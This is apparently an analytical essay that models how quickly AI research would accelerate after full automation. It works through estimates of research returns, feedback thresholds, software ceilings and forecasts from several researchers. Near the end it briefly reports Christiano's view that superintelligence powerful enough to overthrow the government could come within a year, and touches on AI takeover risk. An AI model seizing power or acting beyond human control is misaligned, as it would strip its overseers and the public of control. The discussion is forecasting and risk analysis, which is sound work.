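The difference made Davidson suspect that the 4x figure gave ability too much weight. But Davidson also doubted the lower figure because, combined with the other settings, it implied that doubling effective training compute would help a company less than running twice as many copies, which seemed wrong.

With an estimate of how much judgement is worth, we can compare how much a tenfold gain in efficiency speeds up research with how much it slows it down. The table uses Greenblatt's mixture, Davidson and Houlden's exponents and a fixed supply of chips for experiments. It sets r to 1 and λ and β to 0.6, so a tenfold rise in efficiency cuts the pace of an unchanged research team to a quarter.

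| Effect of ten times the effective compute | Size | Change in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | 3x | × 1.4 |
| Faster copies | 1.25x | × 1.1 |
| Better judgement | 1.2 standard deviations | × 2.1 |
| Improvements harder to find | 10x efficiency | ÷ 4 |
| Net effect | – | × 0.8 |

With these settings, better AI researchers recover most, but not all, of the lost pace. Judgement contributes more than copies and speed combined, although its estimate is the least certain in the table. The result also depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, the highest central estimate for language models, the same mixture would make research about 1.6 times as fast instead of slowing it down.

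### Would a new kind of mind find easy discoveries that people missed?

One of Davidson's readers objected that we can't use past data to predict how quickly superhuman researchers would run out of ideas, because the data come from fields that added more people with roughly the same abilities. Someone who had memorised and understood the whole internet would think differently from any human or group of humans, and might easily make many discoveries that seem nearly impossible to us. Each new AI system that became the most intelligent researcher in the world could find another set of easy discoveries, so research might not get harder in the way it has for people.

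Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better thinking rather than more copies, and called this a big source of uncertainty, but thought we could look for the effect among human researchers. If the smartest researcher finds ideas that nobody else can reach, the step from tenth best to best should be worth more than similar steps lower down, as Davidson guessed it would be. The AI 2027 survey may have missed this because it compared the best with the median.

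Evidence from current models weakens the strongest version of the objection. These models have read far more than any person, yet OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind new models, so broad knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. Models that also matched the best researchers' judgement might do much better, but we have no data on them.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

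Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem of modelling superhuman researchers. They ask how strongly research responds to each small improvement in AI capabilities, which a company could measure without knowing how the AI systems think. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This happens when

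direct effect + (effect of capabilities on new progress × effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is the percentage change in new progress when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and the researchers stay the same, which is 0.4 in the table's example. The rest of the formula measures how much the efficiency gain adds by improving AI capabilities, which then improve research. It would have to add more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1.

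To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product:

r × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

They set r to 1 and measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 came with a gain of 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase adds 15 points. They assume that an improvement in algorithms helps as much as an equal increase in compute. The threshold is 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

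For the actual gain, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, and Opus 4.8. Studies of the older tools didn't show a clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, so

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9% per point, a little under 60% of the strength the loop needs. The calculation leaves out the extra chips and data that companies can buy as better AI brings in more money. Cunningham and colleagues expect this revenue loop to be slower.

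### How firm are the 15% and the 9%?

Both numbers are uncertain. If r were 1.9, the threshold would be 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If r were 0.83, as in the chess data, the threshold would be 19%.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. The staff probably overestimated their productivity gain. Also, if labour has half the weight in research, even a true fourfold gain only doubles research effort, which works out to 4% per point.

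But an average can also hide a recent rise. If all the benefit had come from the last 8 of those 16 points, each of them would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's Slack polls, staff said its most capable internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had. Taken at face value, that gain passes the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, or less than about 2 points if labour has half the weight.

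In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The comparison also describes companies where people still do much of the research, so it may understate how strong the loop would be after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one index point is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. As a rough estimate, if AI systems did all the labour and labour had half the weight, each point would add 7.5–15% to research effort through ability alone. At the top of that range, the loop would be almost exactly at the threshold, and cheaper copies would push it higher.

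Over the 15 points from a tenfold gain, this range implies that research gets 2 to 3.9 times faster, close to Davidson's figures of 2.2x and 4x. The agreement is encouraging, but the range is wide and comes from two studies of older models on different tasks. It shows that the loop could come close to the threshold, but not whether it would pass it.

### Why does Naam think the loop is so much weaker?

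Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, combined with the staff survey, imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Most of that difference could come from how the research gain is measured. The table keeps Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1 and 16 points and changes only that gain.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
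|---|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic's survey, taken literally) | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 2x (same survey, with labour given half the weight) | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| 1.6x (rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI) | 2.9% | 5.2 |
| 1.4x (low end of METR's survey of technical workers) | 2.1% | 7.3 |

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam measures useful work at OpenAI by the number of experiments. This is a harsh measure and leads to the low end of the 5–10x range. Someone who trusts Anthropic's staff instead will get a figure close to that of Cunningham and colleagues.

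Naam's doubts about benchmarks apply here too, since extra index points may add little to real research. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the length of coding task a model can complete. But in the OpenAI data Naam used in September, agents did no better on research tasks in July than on average over the year so far. Anthropic's models helped with or led more than 90% of its research tasks, but completed none entirely on their own. OpenAI later reported higher success rates for October, which suggests that better scores were bringing some real gains.

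The disagreement about extra copies matters more in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each 1% increase in research effort speeds up progress by a fixed percentage. If research instead has the logarithmic returns that Naam finds in experiments with teams of agents, copies alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effort needed for the next. Sustaining it would also require better judgement, which Naam's experiments don't test.

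### What do METR's findings add?

Both estimates came before METR's study of Anthropic, which implies an AI R&D multiplier of about 2.4. With λ at 0.6, that multiplier requires a 4.3-fold increase in research effort, or 9% per point if spread over 16 points. By October 2026, Anthropic's models had probably gained more than 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, they would have gained about 23, which lowers the increase to 6% per point. The loop would then have to be 1.7 to 2.4 times stronger.

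That is much closer to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate than to Naam's. Naam's range would be right only if AI had raised research effort just 1.3 to 1.6 times over 16 points, which would give a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3. Even the bottom of METR's range for the speedup implies a multiplier of about 1.5 if AI caused most of the speedup.

People still disagree about whether AI caused most of the speedup. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that the sceptics include staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If spending on compute explains most of the speedup, METR's result is compatible with a loop as weak as Naam's.

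Research can speed up without the feedback loop getting stronger. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing how much each gain adds to later research with how much harder it makes further progress. More money or staff can speed up research without changing that balance, and a company can cross the threshold while the acceleration is still too slow to notice. Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross it even if no single company does, because companies learn from each other's improvements.

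METR's single average therefore can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. To find out, a company would have to measure how much each new model adds to its research while keeping chips and staff the same. METR has proposed tracking part of this by finding the budget at which human researchers become better value than AI agents on a given optimisation problem. If that budget grew faster with each new index point, the loop would probably be getting stronger.

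Even above the threshold, a gain in ability helps only after the company has trained and deployed a better model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this delay determines how explosive growth can be. Capabilities could head towards infinity in a finite time, as some economic models predict, only if the delay shrank rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth could still be faster than exponential, but capabilities would not become infinite in a finite time.

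### Better at AI research or better at everything?

AI systems could pass the threshold and still be superhuman at only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithmic research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the systems got better at other work no faster than before. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them, and a shortage of suitable data could prevent that.

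Narrow gains will probably come first, because AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check their answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can write large numbers of mathematics problems, keep the ones with verified answers, and provide them as training data for its successors. A model can also practise in simulated environments, much as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Naam thinks models are already superhuman at games and some formal mathematics, but points out that they need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn from experience.

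AI research includes both kinds of work. A program that trains a model faster gets a clear score, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months. Companies report a similar split in their recent models, which generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but fail most complex debugging problems. If this continues, better models could speed up testing and tuning a great deal while adding less judgement than Greenblatt expects. In the calculation for a tenfold gain, most of what the AI researchers added back came from judgement, so the loop would be much weaker without it.

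Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing a good next step is easier than planning a year's research, but it is a large part of the job. Progress in one narrow area could also lead to progress in others. A system good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

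METR's speedup covers only well-specified tasks, so it is mainly evidence about narrow capabilities. The formula for the overall progress multiplier doesn't separate narrow capabilities from broader ones. If the gains stayed narrow, a company with an AI R&D multiplier of 20 might see roughly tenfold progress on work a computer can check and much less on everything else.

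## How quickly would a 20x multiplier fade or grow?

A company that starts full automation with a multiplier of 20 will keep it only if improvements in its AI researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work. Otherwise the multiplier will fade or grow, and we can calculate how fast from the equation behind r if we assume that the company's chips stay fixed and that useful research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. The worked figures are our own illustration, not a published forecast.

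### Deriving the path

The pace of progress is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort and A is software efficiency. Because effort now rises in step with efficiency, we can replace E with A, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does. If A is 1 on the first day and M₀ is the starting multiplier, then

M = M₀ × A^λ / A^β = M₀ / A^a

Here a is β − λ, the amount by which the extra difficulty outweighs the extra effort. Since r is λ/β, we can also write it as

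a = λ(1/r − 1)

It is positive if r is below 1, zero if r is 1, and negative if r is above 1.

The next step brings in time. Let g be the growth rate of efficiency before automation. Efficiency now grows at a rate of g × M. Every 1% rise in efficiency lowers the multiplier by about a%, so the multiplier shrinks at a proportional rate of a × g × M. A high multiplier shrinks faster than a low one because the company is using up the easy discoveries faster. In symbols,

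dM/dt = −a × g × M²

This equation has a simple solution, because it makes 1/M rise by the same amount, a × g, every year. Starting from 1/M₀ and turning the fraction over gives

M(t) = M₀ / (1 + a × g × M₀ × t)

Adding up the multiplier over time gives the total progress by time t, counted in years at the old pace:

years of algorithmic progress = ln(1 + a × g × M₀ × t) / (a × g)

If a is zero, the multiplier stays at M₀ and the total is just M₀ × t.

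Davidson and Houlden simulate the same process one software doubling at a time, with each doubling taking 2^a times as long as the one before.

### What would happen to 20x in the first year?

Suppose M₀ is 20, λ is 0.6, and efficiency used to grow at the GPT-2 rate of 2.5x a year, so that g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If r is 0.5, a is 0.6, and

a × g × M₀ = 0.6 × 0.92 × 20 ≈ 11

The multiplier halves when 11 × t reaches 1, after an eleventh of a year, or about a month. After a full year it is 20 / 12, or about 1.7. The table shows the same calculation for other values of r, including the 0.83 estimated from the chess program Stockfish.

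| r | Time for the multiplier to halve | Multiplier after one year | Algorithmic progress in the year | Rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 months | 1.7x | 4.5 years | 63-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.5 months | 3.5x | 7.4 years | 880-fold |
| 0.83 | 5.3 months | 6.1x | 10.5 years | 15,000-fold |
| 1 | Never | 20x | 20 years | 90 million-fold |
| 1.2 | Never (it grows) | Infinite after 6.5 months | – | – |

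In the first row, the multiplier falls by more than nine-tenths, yet the company still makes four and a half years of progress. How far the multiplier falls depends on how much progress the company has made, not on how much time has passed. At r = 0.5, it halves whenever efficiency rises 3.2-fold, which took about 15 months at the old pace but takes the automated company only one month at first. The second halving takes two months and the third more than four, because the company is slowing down. It makes over half of the year's progress in the first three months.

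The starting multiplier also matters less when r is low. At r = 0.5, a company that started at 10x would make 3.4 years of progress in the first year, and one that started at 40x would make 5.7. All these companies would finish the year at between 1.5x and 1.8x. But at r = 1, quadrupling the starting multiplier would quadruple the progress.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, accept that a high initial speedup could fade very quickly, but they find it hard to believe that a company starting above 20x would make less than three years of overall progress, or about six years of algorithmic progress, in its first year. With our settings, the company makes that three years of progress if r is above about 0.62. Their expectation could therefore hold even if progress didn't speed up after automation, but it would fail at the lowest estimates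 of r.

If experiments stay fixed and labour has only half the weight in research, we should halve both r and λ. Halving r alone would make the multiplier appear to fade twice as fast. With both halved, an original r of 1 becomes 0.5 and λ becomes 0.3, so a is 0.3 instead of the 0.6 in the first row. The multiplier then takes 2.2 months to halve, ends the year at 3.1x, and delivers 6.8 years of progress.

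Even a fairly careful estimate of r is too uncertain to show whether a 20x multiplier would fade or grow. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimated r at 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI researchers, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom of that interval, a 20x multiplier would fall to 1.4x within a year. At the top, the formula would reach infinity in under two months. The paper attributes 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would keep accelerating to one input, the rate at which efficiency has been improving, and 24% to the other five inputs combined.

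### A tenfold increase in about 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. They average the estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace by

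2^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 1.31

so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. A tenfold increase in pace takes about 8.5 doublings. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, round up to nine, and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This looks much slower than the last row of our table, although their average r is higher, because their 4.5 months is the doubling time at today's pace (M₀ = 1 in our notation). They measure how much acceleration the feedback loop would produce by itself, and leave out the jump when hundreds of thousands of AI researchers take over from a few thousand people. With a starting multiplier of 20 and their other settings unchanged, the pace would rise from 20x to 200x in just over three weeks.

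The acceleration would probably be slower than this, because Ho and Whitfill, whose λ of 1.40 we used, consider values above 1 unrealistic. If we keep the same r but lower λ to 0.6, our formula gives 2.9 years for the tenfold increase. If we also replace the 4.5-month doubling time with the GPT-2 rate, the increase takes nearly six years. So an r well above 1 wouldn't necessarily produce a dramatic acceleration within a year, and the initial jump could matter more.

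The formula is also very sensitive near the end. With all of Chan and colleagues' settings, it gives a tenfold pace after 15 months, slightly sooner than their step-by-step sum does, and an infinite pace less than two months later.

### How much better could AI software get?

Efficiency can't become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an infinity in a model as a sign that some factor the model omits must become dominant before then. The model can still describe the early part of the process well, just as exponential growth can describe a population before it runs out of food.

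The most obvious thing our example leaves out is a limit on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when companies automate AI research, software efficiency will still have room to grow by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At r = 1.2, our example passes the low end of that range after 4.9 months and the high end after 6.4 months.

They reach it in two steps. First, they compare AI training with human learning. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They suppose that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the operations needed by four orders of magnitude, give or take two.

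Then they ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be:

- People see little data for the size of their brains. If brains followed the same rules as language models, more data could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000.
- Experts spend only part of their lives studying their own subject, which costs them a factor of at least 3 to 10.
- Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300.
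- Software is free of some physical constraints on brains, such as slow signals between distant regions, which might add a factor of 3 to 100.

Adding smaller gains from better learning algorithms and coordination, and from combining the best of human variation, brings the total to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because they suspect they counted some gains twice.

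Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. It uses the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier estimate. It changes only the first step, by assuming a larger AI training run of 10^29 operations.

Epoch AI's model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), puts the ceiling on software progress much lower, at five orders of magnitude above 2025 software, and companies have already used up some of that room. One argument for this ceiling is that algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude after 2014 and will probably improve by another four. The model's documentation calls the figure highly speculative.

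The choice of ceiling matters a lot if r is 1 or more. Sustaining a 20x pace for a year takes eight orders of magnitude of improvement. Under a ceiling of five, the company would run out of possible improvements after seven and a half months and would probably slow down well before that. If r is 0.7 or less, the company uses fewer than three orders of magnitude in the first year, and the growing difficulty of research slows it down long before it reaches any of these ceilings.

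The higher estimates are hard to trust. Their largest factor applies a rule about language models to the human brain, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule. They also note that the gains would be much bigger than any on record. Even the 22,000-fold gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* set out to explain is only a little over four orders of magnitude. That paper warns that companies may struggle to discover such gains if their computing power stops growing.

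There is even less room to reduce the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability. Greenblatt's automated company needs about a fifth of an H100 for each human-speed researcher, or roughly 2 × 10^14 operations a second. If the whole 90 million-fold gain went into reducing that requirement, each researcher would run on about two million operations a second, a tiny fraction of what a phone can do. Davidson and Houlden rule out a similar case, saying that no software could get a top expert's performance from a basic calculator. They expect much more room to make AI systems more capable with the same computing power. A long period at 20x would therefore depend mostly on making the AI researchers better rather than running more of them.

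### What if r falls along the way?

Progress would probably slow before it reached a ceiling, because r must fall below 1 on the way there. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting the same amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Suppose we add their rule to our example, with r starting at 1.2 and the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range. The multiplier then rises for about two and a half months, peaks at 25x, and falls back to 20x after four and a half months. By the end of the year it is about 4x, and the company has made about 15 years of algorithmic progress. The multiplier no longer goes to infinity, and most of the acceleration disappears, because r drops below 1 after efficiency has risen only 68-fold. Moving the ceiling to either end of their range changes the peak only to 23x or 28x.

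The steady decline is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, which would allow a much larger acceleration, or they might collapse early, for instance if the remaining improvements required huge experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists limits that could stop progress early, including a shortage of training data in some fields, the best possible performance of neural networks, and flaws in the AI system that starts the process.

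Some of the decline may also happen before full automation. If earlier AI systems have sped up research, they will have found many of the easiest improvements. Davidson and Houlden warn that this would reduce both the initial jump and the value of r afterward.

### Chips, training time and experiments

Companies will probably keep buying chips after they automate their research. If the number of chips that run AI researchers grows fourfold a year, research effort grows even if software doesn't improve. In our example, that raises the multiplier after one year from 1.7x to 2.5x at r = 0.5, and from 3.5x to 5.5x at r = 0.7. The year's algorithmic progress rises from 4.5 to 5.3 years at r = 0.5, and from 7.4 to 9.0 years at r = 0.7. This extra progress is useful, but raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 adds more. The calculation leaves out the larger experiments and models that new chips would also allow.

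When progress is speeding up, the formula overstates the acceleration because it ignores the wait for each new model to train. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden require training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which takes one extra doubling of efficiency. At r = 1.2, the pace would then double after 11 doublings of efficiency instead of 10. This requirement hardly changes their overall results.

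This assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the time for each round of improvement is very unlikely to shrink towards zero. If it stops shrinking and each round brings the same proportional gain, growth becomes exponential at a fast but steady rate, then levels off near a ceiling. For example, if each round takes at least two weeks and doubles efficiency, the company gets at most 26 doublings a year, a multiplier of about 20 at the GPT-2 rate, even if r is well above 1.

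A shortage of experiments could slow progress more than either of these. If extra AI researchers stopped helping, the pace would fall rather than level off, because improvements would keep getting harder to find with no growth in effort to compensate. In that case, a would equal β.

In the example with r = 1.2, β is 0.5. If 20x is already the most the company's experiments allow, the multiplier would halve in about six weeks instead of rising to infinity, unless better methods also let the company learn more from each chip. By the end of the year, the multiplier would have fallen to 2x, and the company would have made about five years of algorithmic progress.

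## How much overall AI progress would the first year bring?

Greenblatt claims that a company starting above 20x would make at least three ordinary years of overall progress in its first year. According to the notes to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, this assumes that the company automates its research before 2032 and then goes as fast as it can with no outside obstacles. The date matters because Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to slow by about 2030, as it becomes extremely expensive and AI takes up more of the world's chip-making capacity. An ordinary year would then bring less progress than it does now, so the progress from a given multiplier would equal more years at the 2031 pace than at the 2024 pace.

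### Would a 20x start guarantee three years of progress?

The table converts the algorithmic progress in the 20x example into overall progress, assuming that algorithms contributed half of past progress (s = 0.5).

| r | Algorithmic progress in the first year | Overall progress, compute growing | Overall progress, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |
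| 0.83 | 10.5 years | 5.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 10.5 years | 10 years |

If compute keeps growing, the company makes three years of progress in the first year when r is above about 0.54. Freezing compute lowers the progress in every row by half a year and raises the threshold to 0.62.

The threshold also depends on s, but we shouldn't change s by itself. If algorithms contributed a larger share of past progress, efficiency must have been growing faster, and a company that multiplies a faster rate by 20 uses up the easy improvements sooner. With growing compute, raising s alone from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.48, but the threshold rises if efficiency growth increases to match. Our example has efficiency growing 2.5x a year before automation. With compute growing 4.5x a year, that implies an s of 0.38 and a threshold of 0.63. If efficiency had been growing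 4.5x a year, s would be 0.5 and the threshold 0.66. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, s would be 0.6 and the threshold 0.70. So Greenblatt's claim needs an r of roughly two-thirds, somewhat more than the first calculation suggests.

The estimates of r for AI research and the 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish are all above that. Only the estimates for the whole US economy are clearly too low. The claim looks weaker if the company can't increase its experiments and labour has half the weight in research. In the example with frozen compute, the original estimate of r would then have to be above 0.89. Stockfish's 0.83 would be too low, and the 0.96 estimated from OpenAI's staff and compute would barely be enough.

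However, Greenblatt's claim covers only companies that reach 20x. A company severely limited by a shortage of experiments could hardly get there, so a multiplier above 20 would be evidence that labour matters a lot, which makes the most pessimistic cases less likely.

Three years of progress is also less impressive now than when Greenblatt wrote. METR estimates that Anthropic already makes 1.9 ordinary years of progress in a year, and at that pace it would make three in 19 months. If the claim is wrong, a fully automated company might progress only slightly faster than Anthropic does with human researchers in charge.

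### What did Davidson and Houlden's simulation find?

In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. They don't assume an initial speedup of 20x. They run their model many times with randomly drawn values for the main inputs and count how often it produces a given amount of progress.

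| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of algorithmic progress | 2x to 32x | 8x |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for software to improve | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | About 10 |

They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall progress within a year, and about a 40% chance of that much within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within a year and about 10% within four months. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

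Their median estimate of an 8x speedup is lower than most of the estimates they collected. They got 10x and 28x from Forethought's interviews, 21x from the poll used in AI 2027, and 15x from a simple economic model. They chose a lower figure partly because less capable AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

Their median r of 1.2 comes from a longer series of guesses. They start with Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements after the initial training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for methods that work only on ever larger hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

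Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between an r of 1.2 and an r of 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown. The doubling for capability is especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden base it on toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without the doubling, r would be about 0.6.

To show how much r matters, the next table lists the value needed to make three years of overall progress from different starting speedups. It uses Davidson and Houlden's median exponents and their assumption that software used to double every three months, but keeps r constant.

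| Initial speedup | r needed for three years of progress |
|---|---|
| 2x | 2.3 |
| 4x | 1.2 |
| 8x | 0.90 |
| 16x | 0.74 |
| 32x | 0.64 |

Whether AI makes three years of progress depends mainly on r and less on the initial speedup. Even a 32x initial speedup isn't enough if r is at the bottom of the paper's range, while 2x is enough if r is at the top. Under the paper's distribution for r, the chance of making three years of progress rises from about 20% with a 2x start to almost 80% with a 32x start. The estimate of r also rests on a longer chain of guesses than any other input.

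Whether AI could make ten years of progress also depends on how far software is from its limit. With an 8x start and a constant r of 1.2, our formula would reach infinity in 11 months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering r as software approaches its limit. They think a company could make ten years of progress if the limit is more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns don't fall much until software gets close to it.

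Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that the process would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden take effective compute to have grown tenfold a year, so that would be only about one year of overall progress. noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress can still accelerate if the AI systems doing the research improve quickly enough.

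Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the true value is lower, both the initial speedup and the acceleration would be smaller. But their model also leaves out growth in compute and any new approach that superhuman researchers might discover. They describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact probabilities.

### How long from automated research to superintelligence?

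AI 2027 has a much faster median forecast. It allows eight months to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more to reach superintelligence at every cognitive task. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert this to ten years of progress in 13 months, and give about a 20% chance of even faster progress.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that forecast with a model that simulates progress from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the first version, better methods improved the automated researchers without the company training a new model. In mid-2026 the project added training runs to the simulation, which made very fast transitions less likely.

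The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Brendan Halstead adjusted the time between automated coding and AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead added a six-month minimum for this period in a quarter of the simulations, in case the model had missed steps that must happen one after another. Halstead also capped the period at two, five or ten years in many simulations, because AI could speed up chip production.

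In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI of this second kind will arrive before 2028. If the superhuman AI researcher, which they expect in 2027, has to come first, even the most cautious of them gives at least a 35% chance that both will arrive within about 14 months of the forecast. They therefore think it quite possible that the step from the first to the second will take only months.

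They base this largely on METR's findings at Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In the simulations that match this figure, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher to arrive is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, so its forecast of what happens after full automation is less trustworthy too.

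Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks progress could be very fast. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nothing slows AI development, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano warns that any number for the risk of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable past event from which to calculate it.

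Christiano's argument rests partly on a comparison with mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argues that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if the same occurred in AI research. Christiano accepts that AI research is messier and needs more computing power, but points out that companies are investing much more in automating it. The comparison shows that AI can pack years of progress into a month in a field limited mainly by thinking, but it is much weaker evidence about a field where researchers have to wait for experiments.

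Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus, even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, is that those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed case for a slower transition in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointing out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think the main obstacle comes afterwards, when AI systems need data from other fields to get better at other work. They could accept everything METR found and still expect years to pass between the superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't examined it closely, and so identifies a gap in the fast forecasts without estimating how long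 the step would take.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up research as much as the fast forecasts assume. Faster growth in experiment compute could explain part of the speedup in overall progress, since a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli earlier attributed METR's result to researchers working seven times faster, but that would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which Tadepalli now finds hard to believe.

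Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, even though many people thought its internal models were weaker. Catching up should have been difficult if AI help already decided who was ahead. This is only modest evidence, since DeepMind also has plenty of chips and its internal models may have been better than outsiders assumed.

Tom Davidson's view has changed less than the AI Futures Project's. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because compute could still run short later. Without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make overall progress two to three times as fast. The first year would then bring two to three years of progress, which puts Greenblatt's three years at the top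 of the range. A company progressing at that rate would have an AI R&D multiplier of only about 3 to 6, far below 20.

### What would three years of progress amount to?

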